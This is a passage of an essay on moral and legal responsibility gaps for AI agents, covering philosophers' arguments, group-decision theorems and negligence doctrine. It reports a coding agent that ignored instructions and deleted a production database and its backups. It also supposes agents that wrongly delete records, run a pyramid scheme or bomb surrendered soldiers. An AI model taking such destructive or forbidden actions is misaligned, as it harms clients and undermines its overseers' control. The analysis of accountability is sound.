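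An example in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) supports the fourth step. An engineer builds an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict with any precision once it sets off. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The vehicle's unpredictability doesn't excuse her and, if anything, gave her more reason to be careful.

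But the fourth step also includes the claim that whenever blame is fitting, there is someone to blame, and the example of one careless engineer doesn't prove that. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks rely on the principle that we can have a reason to do something only if we can do it. If blame is fitting, we have a reason to blame someone, so it must be possible to blame someone. On this principle, a gap as they define it is a contradiction. The principle doesn't rule out a gap in which blame only seems fitting, and still seems so after a careful inquiry has found nobody at fault.

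Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also try to explain away the feeling that some blame is missing. On their account, people imagine a human doing what the machine did, then look for someone to bear the blame that human would have deserved. They think a young child is a better comparison, because a child can also do harm without being a moral agent. When a toddler knocks over a vase, we may ask whether the parents were watching, but if they were, we don't feel that some blame is missing.

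One proposal is to replace the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. An agent has a control gap when its actual control over events falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack this ability, but its makers can build it to behave as if it had it. In practice, an agent has a control gap if it exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. The people who build, approve and run such agents have a duty to close these gaps, for example through safety engineering or human supervision.

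The maintenance agent had a control gap if it was able to delete the only copy of a client's records and was not built to recognise when it shouldn't. The gap would have been there even during the year when nothing went wrong. People can therefore look for control gaps before any harm occurs, without having to predict a particular act.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are less convincing when they say that any blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk. An agent might have a serious fault that no available test would have revealed. Missing it would be blameless, but nobody would have accepted the risk. The victims of such a fault have suffered something worse than an ordinary accident, even if Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right that no one is to blame.

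### After a blameless accident

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people are still responsible for an accident that wasn't their fault, in the sense that they are answerable for it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to tell the parents that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer if they ask what happened and whether he was careful, and they are entitled to hear it from him even if they already know the facts.

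Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is strictly answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. To explain why, Kiener adapts the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason persists when we fail to act on it. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today and don't, I have a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver took every precaution his duty required, but the precautions failed to protect the child, so the next best thing he can do is answer to the parents.

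Like strict liability, this requires no fault, but Kiener is writing about morality, and about explanations rather than punishment or compensation. Evidence that the driver took care also matters, because it can clear him of blame.

Kiener applies the idea to a self-driving car that skids in fog. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a short break in the fog for safe conditions. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and in a realistic case so are testers, regulators and many others. Kiener concludes that AI produces an "abundance" of responsibility. The difficulty is then practical, because it isn't feasible to hold everyone answerable and it would be unjust to pick out a few people arbitrarily.

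Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't count this as genuine moral responsibility. Many think a person is answerable only for what reflects her judgment, and the lorry driver's judgment was sound. The clinic's owner might also still want someone to blame, even after a dozen sincere explanations. Kiener responds that an inquiry may still uncover fault, and he challenges critics to say what blame would add once people reliably answer for the harm they cause. Critics could reply that explanations take little effort for a large company, which could send the same apology after every deletion.

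Königs is less worried about the absence of blame. He says a gap exists when an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what it did. He accepts that this may sometimes happen, but only when nobody was careless or malicious, and he asks people who worry about gaps to specify when it does. He responds to the fear that gaps would encourage harmful behaviour by arguing that careless people can still fairly be blamed, so they still have a reason to take care.

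Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about words. Königs notes that if a gap existed only where holding someone responsible was appropriate, he would say there are no gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) recommends splitting the concept into two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

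Königs expects engineers to foresee and limit the risk of harm. Champagne's more substantial objection is that nobody can do this for a truly autonomous machine, any more than parents can for their adult children. He means machines with something like free will, which he says nobody has built yet. He compares them to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys, and asks whether we would give such guns to the police. Presumably we wouldn't, and if a police chief did, we would hardly excuse her because the bullets had minds of their own. Champagne himself says that people can refuse to release such machines, or we can demand that those who release them answer for it. This is close to the view that responsibility lies in the decision to delegate.

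### What the delegator had to foresee

Tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision raises the question of whether the harm was foreseeable then. When the drunk driver started drinking, he knew that drunk drivers hit people. The storage company may have had no comparable knowledge when it gave the maintenance agent permission to delete. If it could not have foreseen the loss then either, it has the same excuse for the earlier decision. This is known as the tracing problem.

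In one of Porter's examples, the developers of a study assistant work hard to keep racist and sexist language out of it. While helping a 17-year-old with an essay on the Holocaust, it supplies graphic accounts of medical experiments on children, and the student has flashbacks for weeks. The developers had apparently not considered this kind of harmful content. Porter adds that even regulators and developers may be unable to estimate the probability of a harm, because they can't list everything that might happen once people start using the system.

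Himmelreich replies that only the possibility of a mistake had to be foreseeable. No person or weapon is perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, and he considers this "trivial enough for anyone to foresee". Armed forces also test weapons before using them, so a commander is likely to know how often they malfunction. He points out that even Robert Sparrow, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, thinks using a merely unreliable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, and that the officer who decides to fire remains responsible.

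Arithmetic supports Himmelreich. If the maintenance agent again fails on one job in 10,000, and its failures are independent, the technician can be 99.99 per cent confident about tonight's job. But the chance of at least one wrongful deletion is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, over 10,000 jobs, and about 95 per cent over 30,000. A company that runs the agent for long enough should therefore expect a wrongful deletion, even though each one would surprise the technician.

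However, knowing that something might go wrong cannot be enough for blame. Something might go wrong with any delegated task, even asking a neighbour to water the plants. If knowing this were enough, every delegator would meet the epistemic condition, and it would excuse nobody. A delegator is blameworthy only if she could have foreseen roughly what kind of harm might occur, and could have seen that it was likely or serious enough to call for precautions she didn't take.

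She doesn't need to foresee how the harm will come about. In another of Porter's examples, a robot that helps care-home residents stand up wrenches a man's shoulders and wrists because he expressed his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower was making noise outside. Nobody could have been expected to predict that combination. But a designer of robots that lift frail people should consider that one might pull too hard, and could limit its force without predicting what would make it do so.

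Even Kiener's strict answerability seems to require some foresight. It applies only to people who were obliged to guard against the type of harm that occurred, and it is hard to see how anyone could be obliged to guard against a type that nobody could have imagined. His examples are all familiar dangers, such as cars hitting pedestrians and medical systems misdiagnosing patients.

The epistemic condition therefore still applies, but to the risk at the time of delegation rather than to the act that later causes the harm. A manager who knows that she can't tell what an agent will do has a reason not to give it access to anything irreplaceable, and if she gives it access anyway, her ignorance counts against her. She has an excuse if she had good grounds for thinking the risk was small and it turned out to be large. In that case, it hardly matters whether she could have predicted the particular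 act.

### A predictable thief and a predictable machine

Suppose a hotel manager knows for certain that a cleaner will steal a guest's necklace on Tuesday, and gives him the key to her room anyway. The guest can blame them both. The cleaner can't excuse himself by saying the manager knew he would do it, because he took the necklace for his own reasons and could have responded to better ones. Being predictable doesn't make an act any less one's own. If I can predict that an honest friend will refuse a bribe, she still deserves credit for refusing.

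The manager's foreknowledge makes her blameworthy too, but it doesn't reduce the thief's blame. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie". According to Porter, a human proxy shares responsibility with the principal when he knowingly carries out an immoral task or when he deliberately goes beyond his instructions, as the thief does.

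If the manager sends in a robot instead of the cleaner, knowing it will throw the necklace away with the rubbish, she is to blame and the robot is not. Porter thinks future machines might conceivably bear a little responsibility, but she doesn't regard today's as moral agents. She compares them to a mosquito, which can give someone malaria without doing anything immoral.

Without the forecast, the manager is blameless if she checked the cleaner's references and had no reason to suspect him, but the guest can still blame the cleaner. If she tested the robot properly and had no reason to expect a fault, the guest may have nobody to blame. The cleaner was just as unpredictable as the robot, so unpredictability alone can't create a gap in blame, and the proxy must also be unable to bear blame.

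A forecast would close that gap by removing the manager's excuse, as it did for the operations manager at the storage company. Either way, the hotel may have to pay for the cleaner's theft under vicarious liability.

### The PocketOS deletion

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database and backups had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked, so the deletion was a surprise. But the agent could delete them only because its access allowed it, and people can check in advance what each credential permits and whether the backups would survive the loss of the main database.

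The prohibition on destructive commands shows that whoever wrote it had foreseen this type of harm, though not the particular incident. It was also a weak precaution, because an instruction protects data only if the agent obeys it. A credential that doesn't permit deletion protects data whatever the agent does.

PocketOS was a victim of the deletion, but on Kiener's view it was also answerable for it. The car-rental businesses that lost service could reasonably ask PocketOS why an agent could reach the production database, and they could ask Cursor and Anthropic similar questions. None of these companies could refuse to answer by saying that nobody had predicted the deletion.

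Blame depends partly on what people knew. If someone at PocketOS knew that the agent could delete both the database and the backups, and let it work without other safeguards, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would have good reason to call that person indirectly blameworthy. But a credential sometimes permits more than its holder has reason to suspect. If that happened here, the access was a surprise too, and some of the blame might belong to whoever designed the credential.

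Someone could have predicted this deletion only by knowing that the agent would run into mismatched credentials and how it would try to get round them. They could have kept one backup out of its reach without knowing either.

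## The case that a gap would survive perfect prediction

If the operations manager knows that the maintenance agent will delete the clinic's only records and lets it run, he is to blame. Philosophers who expect a gap to survive perfect prediction can accept this. They point out that things other than blame can also be missing after a harm. They also argue that people who know exactly what is coming may still have a defence, because none of them could have stopped it alone or because they had good reason to let it happen.

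### What a forecast would do for four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They trace these gaps to different causes, only some of which involve prediction.

A culpability gap arises when AI gives people new and legitimate excuses. A forecast would remove the excuse "I couldn't have known", but not always "I couldn't have prevented it". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the parties behind one automated car: a driver, a manufacturer, a software supplier, a machine-learning firm, other drivers whose data the system uses, and agencies for standards, traffic and licensing. If the licensing agency learned an hour ahead that the car would crash, it might have no way to stop it.

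Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate a gap in moral accountability with a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis because she relied on a system whose workings nobody can follow. Suppose she had a book listing the system's diagnosis for every patient she would ever see. She could predict every diagnosis, but the book wouldn't help her explain to a patient why the system had diagnosed him with cancer. Being able to explain a system's behaviour doesn't guarantee being able to predict it either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that a few experts may be able to explain a complex system's behaviour, but only slowly and after the fact.

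Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Suppose such software rejected every application that lacked a second signature. Applicants could soon predict the result, and campaigners could object before anyone else lost money, but they would still need an official who was obliged to listen.

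Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harms. A gap appears when people don't recognise this duty, as when a technology manager believes that her product's side effects are not her concern. It also appears when they lack the training or motivation to fulfil it. The operations manager had a perfect forecast and ignored it because stopping the job was a nuisance, so prediction doesn't close this gap.

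However, the manager neglected a duty and is to blame, so somebody meets the conditions for responsibility. The same is true of a contractor who could explain an error and refuses. These are failures to act responsibly or to hold people to account, and calling them responsibility gaps stretches the term. The doctor comes closer to a real gap, since nobody can give her patient the explanation he wants, but she can still explain why she trusted the system.

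### Machines that nobody can punish

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least respect we owe an enemy. Like Himmelreich, he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. He then asks whom to charge with a war crime.

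The programmers have an excuse if they warned the buyers about this limitation, or if the machine has learned to make choices of its own. The commander has an excuse because his orders influence what the machine does without determining it. An army could lock up or destroy the machine itself, but Sparrow doesn't count this as punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that would seriously wrong it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

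Sparrow expects such machines to be hard to predict, but he doesn't think unpredictability is the whole problem. If it were, his comparison with long-range artillery would apply, and the commander would be responsible. He compares the machines to child soldiers. A child assassin may kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. Yet the child is too young to be fully responsible, and in Sparrow's view the adults who give the orders don't control what the child does.

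The comparison works against Sparrow if foresight is perfect. If a warlord knows which villager a child will shoot and sends the child anyway, hardly anyone would say that the child's limited autonomy excuses the warlord. Using a child makes the warlord's act worse. Sparrow relies on the principle that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, but the hotel manager who gives a known thief a key is a counterexample. A commander who launches the aircraft knowing that it will bomb the prisoners can fairly be put on trial, so it hardly matters that nobody can punish the aircraft.

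In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher describes a retribution gap, where people want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves to be punished. He cites experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and the victims will look for someone to blame. But robots can't deserve punishment, and often their makers won't either.

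Danaher gives two reasons why a robot's makers may not deserve punishment. Machines that learn can surprise their makers, as Matthias points out, and robots are built by large teams, so each member has little control over the finished machine and deserves only a little blame. A forecast removes only the first reason. A junior engineer who foresees a death may only be able to complain or resign. Danaher thinks that only intention, recklessness or gross negligence deserves retribution, and an executive who reads the same forecast and approves the sale is at least reckless, because they know the robot will kill someone.

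He also discusses a proposal to make senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. He worries that this could be unfair, as many people think it was to Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita was allegedly unaware of the crimes. A manager who had a perfect forecast and could act on it would not have that excuse.

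Danaher accepts that a strict believer in retribution may see no gap here, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries that frustrated victims may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. Whether this means responsibility is missing depends on what responsibility is. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon contrast two kinds of theory. In the first, facts about a person's abilities, such as her control and knowledge, settle whether she is responsible, and resentment is at best a clue to those facts. In the second, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, she is responsible because resentment or a similar response is fitting. Oimann and Tollon found no author who believed in the gap and held the second kind of theory. They also deny that making a system transparent and tracing every cause would close the gap.

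### Deaths that everyone foresees

A person who foresees a death and lets it happen is not always to blame. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in a country of ten million, and a fleet of self-driving cars would kill 100. Each person's yearly risk would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The transport minister approves the fleet, knowing that about 100 people will die.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish three ways of escaping blame. An excuse, such as coercion or dizziness, concerns the particular situation. An exemption applies to those who lack moral control, such as young children. A justification means that the person did nothing wrong because another obligation outweighed the one they failed to meet, as when someone breaks a promise to help a friend move because their own mother needs urgent care. The minister still has a justification despite knowing about the deaths.

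Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a similar defence by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. We accept that a bridge may occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable, provided the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller argue that we can accept AI on similar terms if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this tends to leave engineers to set the standard, and engineers may sincerely think they have done enough when the public would disagree.

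Perfect prediction would threaten the minister's justification. If she received a list of the 100 victims, with the date and place of each death, she should cancel those journeys. If she could cancel them and didn't, the deaths would no longer be an unavoidable result of saving other people, and she would be to blame for them.

Suppose instead that she could only run the whole fleet or ban it. The fleet would make almost everyone safer, but not the people on the list, nearly all of whom would have survived the year with human drivers. She might still be right to run it, because 900 more people would live. But she could no longer justify the decision to the people on the list by saying that it lowered their risk, because she would know that the fleet would kill them.

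This case is harder than the commander's, but like the hospital's false alarms, it leaves no responsibility gap, because the minister must answer for her own decision. The bereaved families may still want someone punished even if no one deserves it, and the gap Danaher describes between the desire for punishment and what people deserve would then survive perfect prediction.

### When nobody could have prevented it alone

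The problem of many hands is a stronger candidate. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow an example in which many people each contribute a tiny share of pollution. It would make little sense to hold each person legally liable for her share, though we might still blame or shame her for it. Everyone can know what the pollution will do, so unpredictability doesn't cause the difficulty.

The storage company could have the same problem. Suppose its agent waits 30 days before permanently erasing a discarded folder. Ten department heads each ask for one day less, to save money, and the wait falls to 20 days. A client asks for a folder on day 23 and finds it gone. If any one of the ten had not asked, the agent would have waited 21 days and the folder would still have been gone. Each department head could have foreseen this and could still truthfully say that her own request made no difference.

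Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, make this kind of excuse exact. On their definition, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had an available action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Their main example is clemency for a prisoner on death row. In many US states, a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare him:

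| | Governor refuses | Governor grants |
|---|---|---|
| **Board refuses** | prisoner dies | prisoner dies |
| **Board supports** | prisoner dies | prisoner lives |

Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later proves that the prisoner was innocent. Neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed his survival alone, because the other might still have refused, so neither is responsible on this definition.

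Letting one party decide first sometimes closes the gap. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman and two men that must send a man and a woman in matching colours to an opening ceremony. If all three choose their costumes independently, nobody can ensure a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. In the clemency case, the board normally decides first. If it supports the prisoner, the governor can save him, and she is responsible if she refuses. But if the board refuses, neither is responsible, because the governor can no longer save him and the board could not have saved him alone. The same gap can arise if the governor decides first and refuses.

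Perfect prediction has much the same effect as going last. If the governor knows that the board will support the prisoner, she knows that her own decision will determine the outcome, and the same is true of the board if it knows that she will grant clemency. So foreknowledge makes either one responsible if it alone refuses, but if both are going to refuse, foreknowledge strengthens their excuses, because each knows that changing its own decision would achieve nothing.

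Two perfectly predictable agents could still leave a responsibility gap. Suppose a pharmacy will release a drug only if a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent both approve, and different firms run the two agents. The hospital's agent rejects anyone whose last blood test is more than 30 days old, and the insurer's agent rejects anyone who changed policy that month. Both rules are public, and neither agent has any random element. Both agents reject a patient with a 31-day-old test and a new policy, and she dies without the drug. Anyone with her file could have predicted both rejections, yet each firm can correctly say that she would have died even if its own agent had approved.

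Jiang and Naumov think that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Passing it on doesn't help here, because each firm has the same excuse as its agent. In practice, a firm that foresaw the deadlock could warn the patient's doctor or urge the other firm to make an exception, options the table leaves out. But as long as the other firm could ignore the warning, it would not guarantee the patient's survival, so neither firm would be responsible on the strict definition.

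### Is responsibility the power to guarantee prevention?

The main objection to the clemency result is that it depends on this definition. Another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, about a road accident, shows how far the definition is from ordinary blame. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. He could have guaranteed no collision by driving on, but the lorry was too heavy to stop in time. Under the definition, the injured uncle is therefore responsible and the lorry driver is not. Responsibility in this sense depends on who could have prevented the outcome, and that person may have done nothing wrong.

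Jiang and Naumov mention a rival, the "seeing-to-it" form of responsibility, on which a person is responsible if her action guaranteed the outcome. The board's refusal and the governor's refusal each guaranteed the prisoner's death, so both are responsible and the gap disappears. The two firms that refused the drug are also responsible.

But the rival definition creates gaps elsewhere. Jiang and Naumov describe two factories on a river, where the fish die only if both pollute. If both do, each is responsible in the sense that it could have prevented the deaths by not polluting. But neither is responsible on the seeing-to-it definition, because neither factory's pollution guaranteed the deaths. The fish would have lived if the other factory had not polluted. Foreknowledge would help here, because a factory that knows the other will pollute also knows that its own pollution will kill the fish.

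Jiang and Naumov take their definition from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who formulated the principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise. But Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 to reject it. In his best-known kind of counterexample, a man does something for his own reasons, unaware that someone would have forced him to if he had hesitated. He couldn't have avoided doing it, but he seems fully responsible. Similarly, if the governor refuses clemency out of spite, the board's refusal seems irrelevant to whether she deserves blame.

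We could also hold the board and the governor jointly responsible, because together they could have saved the prisoner. Or we could hold responsible whoever designed a procedure in which one mistaken refusal is fatal and nobody can appeal. Both suggestions are plausible for the two approval agents, where the pharmacy, the hospital and the insurer presumably agreed to the arrangement and could have added a human to overrule the agents.

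Jiang and Naumov review theorems showing that, under certain conditions, a procedure without gaps must give one person the power to decide the outcome. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied group decisions in which everyone ranks the options at once by fixed criteria. They proved that such a procedure must be a dictatorship if it has no gaps and never makes different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome. Naumov and Tao studied decisions made in several steps. They showed that if everyone knows everything that has happened so far, the procedures without gaps are exactly the "elected dictatorships", in which every possible course of events includes a moment when one participant can guarantee either result. The clemency procedure is not an elected dictatorship, because once the board has refused, nobody can save the prisoner.

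Jiang and Naumov study decisions in which each participant acts once, in a fixed order, and they find many non-trivial procedures without gaps. But checking a long chain of approvals for gaps is difficult. It means checking, for every combination of choices that ends badly, whether some participant could have ensured a good result whatever the later participants did. A chain of 30 yes-or-no decisions has over a billion combinations, and Jiang and Naumov's results imply, on standard assumptions in computer science, that no method is efficient for all such chains. People might therefore know every rule in a large system of approval agents and still be unable to tell whether it contains a gap.

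### Organisations whose members all have excuses

The philosopher David Copp describes a different way a responsibility gap can arise. *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis* (Botting 2011) discusses Copp's example of a prime minister whom kidnappers threaten to kill unless she releases a dangerous prisoner. Only she has the authority to release him, and she does so. Copp argues that she is not to blame, because she had a strong reason to save her own life. But the government had no such reason, since the kidnappers had not threatened it. He concludes that the government is responsible for the release even though none of its members is.

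The prime minister knows exactly what she is doing, so better prediction would change nothing. It would matter more in Copp's other case, in which three of a prison board's four members vote down a plan to improve security, each for good private reasons, and a riot follows. A forecast of the riot would remove a member's excuse if she had voted against the plan because she thought a riot unlikely, but not if she had done so because someone had threatened her family.

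Other philosophers doubt that a group loses the excuses its members have. Ludwig imagines that one of the three, Ted, is the board's only member and has the same excuse. Ludwig argues that if we excuse Ted, we can't blame the board, because nobody else is on it. Botting replies that Ted's reasons are his own and not the board's. Botting may be right about obligations, but it is hard to see what blaming the board adds if every member acted reasonably. The injured prisoners could more sensibly demand compensation or a change in the rules.

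Veluwenkamp and Hindriks read Copp as arguing that an organisation must itself be a moral agent, because otherwise nobody would be to blame for some of its wrongs. If he is right, the organisation fills the gap, whether or not anyone predicted the harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that corporations are responsible agents because they have autonomy, normative judgment and self-control. *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?* argues that if this is true, a liberal democracy should let them vote, which is a drawback of treating organisations as moral agents.

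### Criminal law and the innocent agent

Prediction would make the biggest difference in criminal law, because guilt there often depends on what a person knew or intended. When someone uses an unwitting person to commit a crime, the law treats the crime as his own and the unwitting person as what the legal scholar Glanville Williams called a "puppet". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains this doctrine of innocent agency with the old case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and, not knowing about the poison, passed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, and his wife was innocent.

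An AI agent that buys, sells or deletes things on someone's behalf is in a similar position, except that the law treats it as software, not a person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to run the meetings. The paper concludes that nobody is liable, because the agent can't be guilty, the developer and the user didn't intend a crime, and the hired workers may not know what they are part of. But a user who gave the instruction knowing what the agent would do could hardly claim that he had no part in the scheme.

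The doctrine also covers some cases of many hands. In another of the paper's examples, a user gets an agent to plan a terrorist attack, and the agent pays different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space and buy tickets to a sporting event. Each purchase is legal and each buyer is innocent, but the user who ordered the attack is guilty. If the buyers could foresee the attack too, ignorance would no longer protect them, and more people would be guilty.

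Foreseeing a crime is not the same as committing it. In English law, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was a virtually certain result of his act and he knew this, so a perfect forecast would be strong evidence against anyone who launched a lethal agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites an older rule under which someone who helped another person commit one crime could be convicted of a further crime if he foresaw that the other person might commit it. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2016 and now treats foresight as evidence of intention, not a substitute for it. Someone who only reads the forecast, such as the clerk who can neither stop the storage company's job nor warn anyone, commits no crime by knowing what will happen.

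## What negligence law requires people to foresee

In law, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated it. A negligence claim therefore does not usually require proof that the defendant actually foresaw the risk, although a criminal court often has to decide what a defendant foresaw. The storage company has no defence merely because nobody there expected the maintenance agent to delete the clinic's records.

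Some legal scholars doubt that this test works for AI. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) summarises Yavar Bathaee's argument that if the people who build a system can't foresee what it will do, courts can hardly expect a reasonable person to. That would be a serious problem if the clinic had to prove that someone could have foreseen this particular deletion, but it would usually have to prove much less.

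### Duty, breach and proximate cause

In the United States, a person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that the breach in fact caused her an injury, and that the breach was a "proximate cause", meaning that it was connected closely enough to the injury for liability. Foreseeability can affect the duty, the breach and the proximate cause, each in a different way.

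A duty of care is an obligation to be reasonably careful towards someone. The most famous American case about it is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A guard helping a man onto a moving train dislodged the man's parcel, which contained fireworks. They exploded, and scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Judge Cardozo held that the railway had breached no duty to her, because nobody could have foreseen that mishandling an ordinary-looking parcel would endanger a woman standing so far away. Judge Andrews disagreed, arguing that we owe a duty of care to everyone and that proximate cause should settle how far liability extends.

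American states still disagree about how foreseeability bears on whether a defendant owed a duty. According to Abungu, courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty, courts in Oregon effectively presume it, and courts in New York look closely at the facts of each case. The difference matters because judges decide duty, while juries usually decide breach and proximate cause. Where foreseeability is part of duty, a judge who finds the harm unforeseeable can end the case before a jury hears it.

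A defendant breaches his duty if he takes less care than a reasonable person would have taken. That depends on how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was, and on what precautions he could have taken. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, it is careless to omit the precaution when

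*B* < *P* × *L*

A barge owner can apply this test without knowing on which day the barge will break loose.

Breach depends on the risk a person took, so luck doesn't affect it. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent, although the second driver will owe far more in damages.

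Under the doctrine of proximate cause, careless people are not liable for every remote result of their actions. A Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Courts can be generous to victims when deciding what was foreseeable. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court treated the death as foreseeable.

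### The type of harm and the way it happens

English courts call the same problem remoteness, and two of their leading cases concern fires. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, hot metal set fire to floating cotton waste, and the burning oil damaged the wharf. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled in 1961 that the company operating the ship was not liable for the fire. Anyone could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but on the evidence, nobody could reasonably have known that it would burn on water.

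In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning one of the boys, who was eight. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable even though the explosion was unforeseeable. It was obvious that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might burn himself, and it didn't matter that these burns came about in an unexpected way.

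Together, these cases require a reasonable person to foresee the type of harm, but not the sequence of events that leads to it. For the storage company, the type of harm is the loss of files that a client still needs. The receptionist's choice of a folder name beginning with "old" is part of the sequence.

However, courts have no fixed rule for what counts as the same type of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a cauldron of molten chemicals. A minute or two later, the chemicals erupted and burned a man standing nearby. He lost in the Court of Appeal, which distinguished a foreseeable splash from an eruption caused by a chemical reaction that nobody knew about, even though either could burn someone.

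Judges can disagree about how to describe the harm that had to be foreseen, even in the same case. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotten boat on its land. A 14-year-old boy jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on him and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council had to foresee only that a child might fall through the planks. The House of Lords thought it had to foresee that children would meddle with the boat and hurt themselves in some way, so the boy won.

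The clinic's claim is open to the same treatment:

| How a lawyer might describe the loss | Was it foreseeable? |
|---|---|
| The agent caused a client some kind of loss | Yes, but so is almost everything |
| The agent deleted files that a client needed | Yes, to anyone who lets an agent delete clients' files |
| The agent deleted the only copy of a clinic's patient records | Probably, if the company knew that clinics were among its clients |
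| The agent deleted the records because a receptionist had moved them into a folder whose name began with "old" | Probably not |

The clinic's lawyers will prefer the broader descriptions, and the company's lawyers the narrower ones. A court can choose between them by asking which risk made the defendant's conduct careless. Suppose a man hands a loaded gun to a small child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. He was careless because she might shoot someone, so he isn't liable in negligence for the broken toe. Letting an agent delete clients' files without checks is careless because it might delete something a client needs. That is what happened to the clinic, so the second description is the natural one.

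Selbst may be right that many individual AI errors are unforeseeable, but this matters little because a claimant needs only to show that the type of harm was foreseeable. A difficulty remains for harms like the fire in Sydney Harbour, where a reasonable person could not have known that this type of harm was possible.

### One deletion in 50,000 runs

Suppose the storage company's agent runs 100,000 times a year and wrongly deletes data once in every 50,000 runs, costing clients $500,000 each time. The company could require a person to approve each deletion. This would cost $200,000 a year, including staff time, and would prevent 90 per cent of the wrong deletions. Suppose also that the company owes its clients a duty to look after their files, as a storage company normally would under its contracts.

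Without the confirmation step, the company should expect two wrongful deletions a year, costing $1,000,000 in total. The step would prevent an average of 1.8 of them, saving $900,000, and would cost $200,000. For each run, the company would spend $2 to reduce the expected loss from $10 to $1. Omitting the step is therefore negligent by Learned Hand's test, even though tonight's run has only a 0.002 per cent chance of failing and nobody can predict which run will fail.

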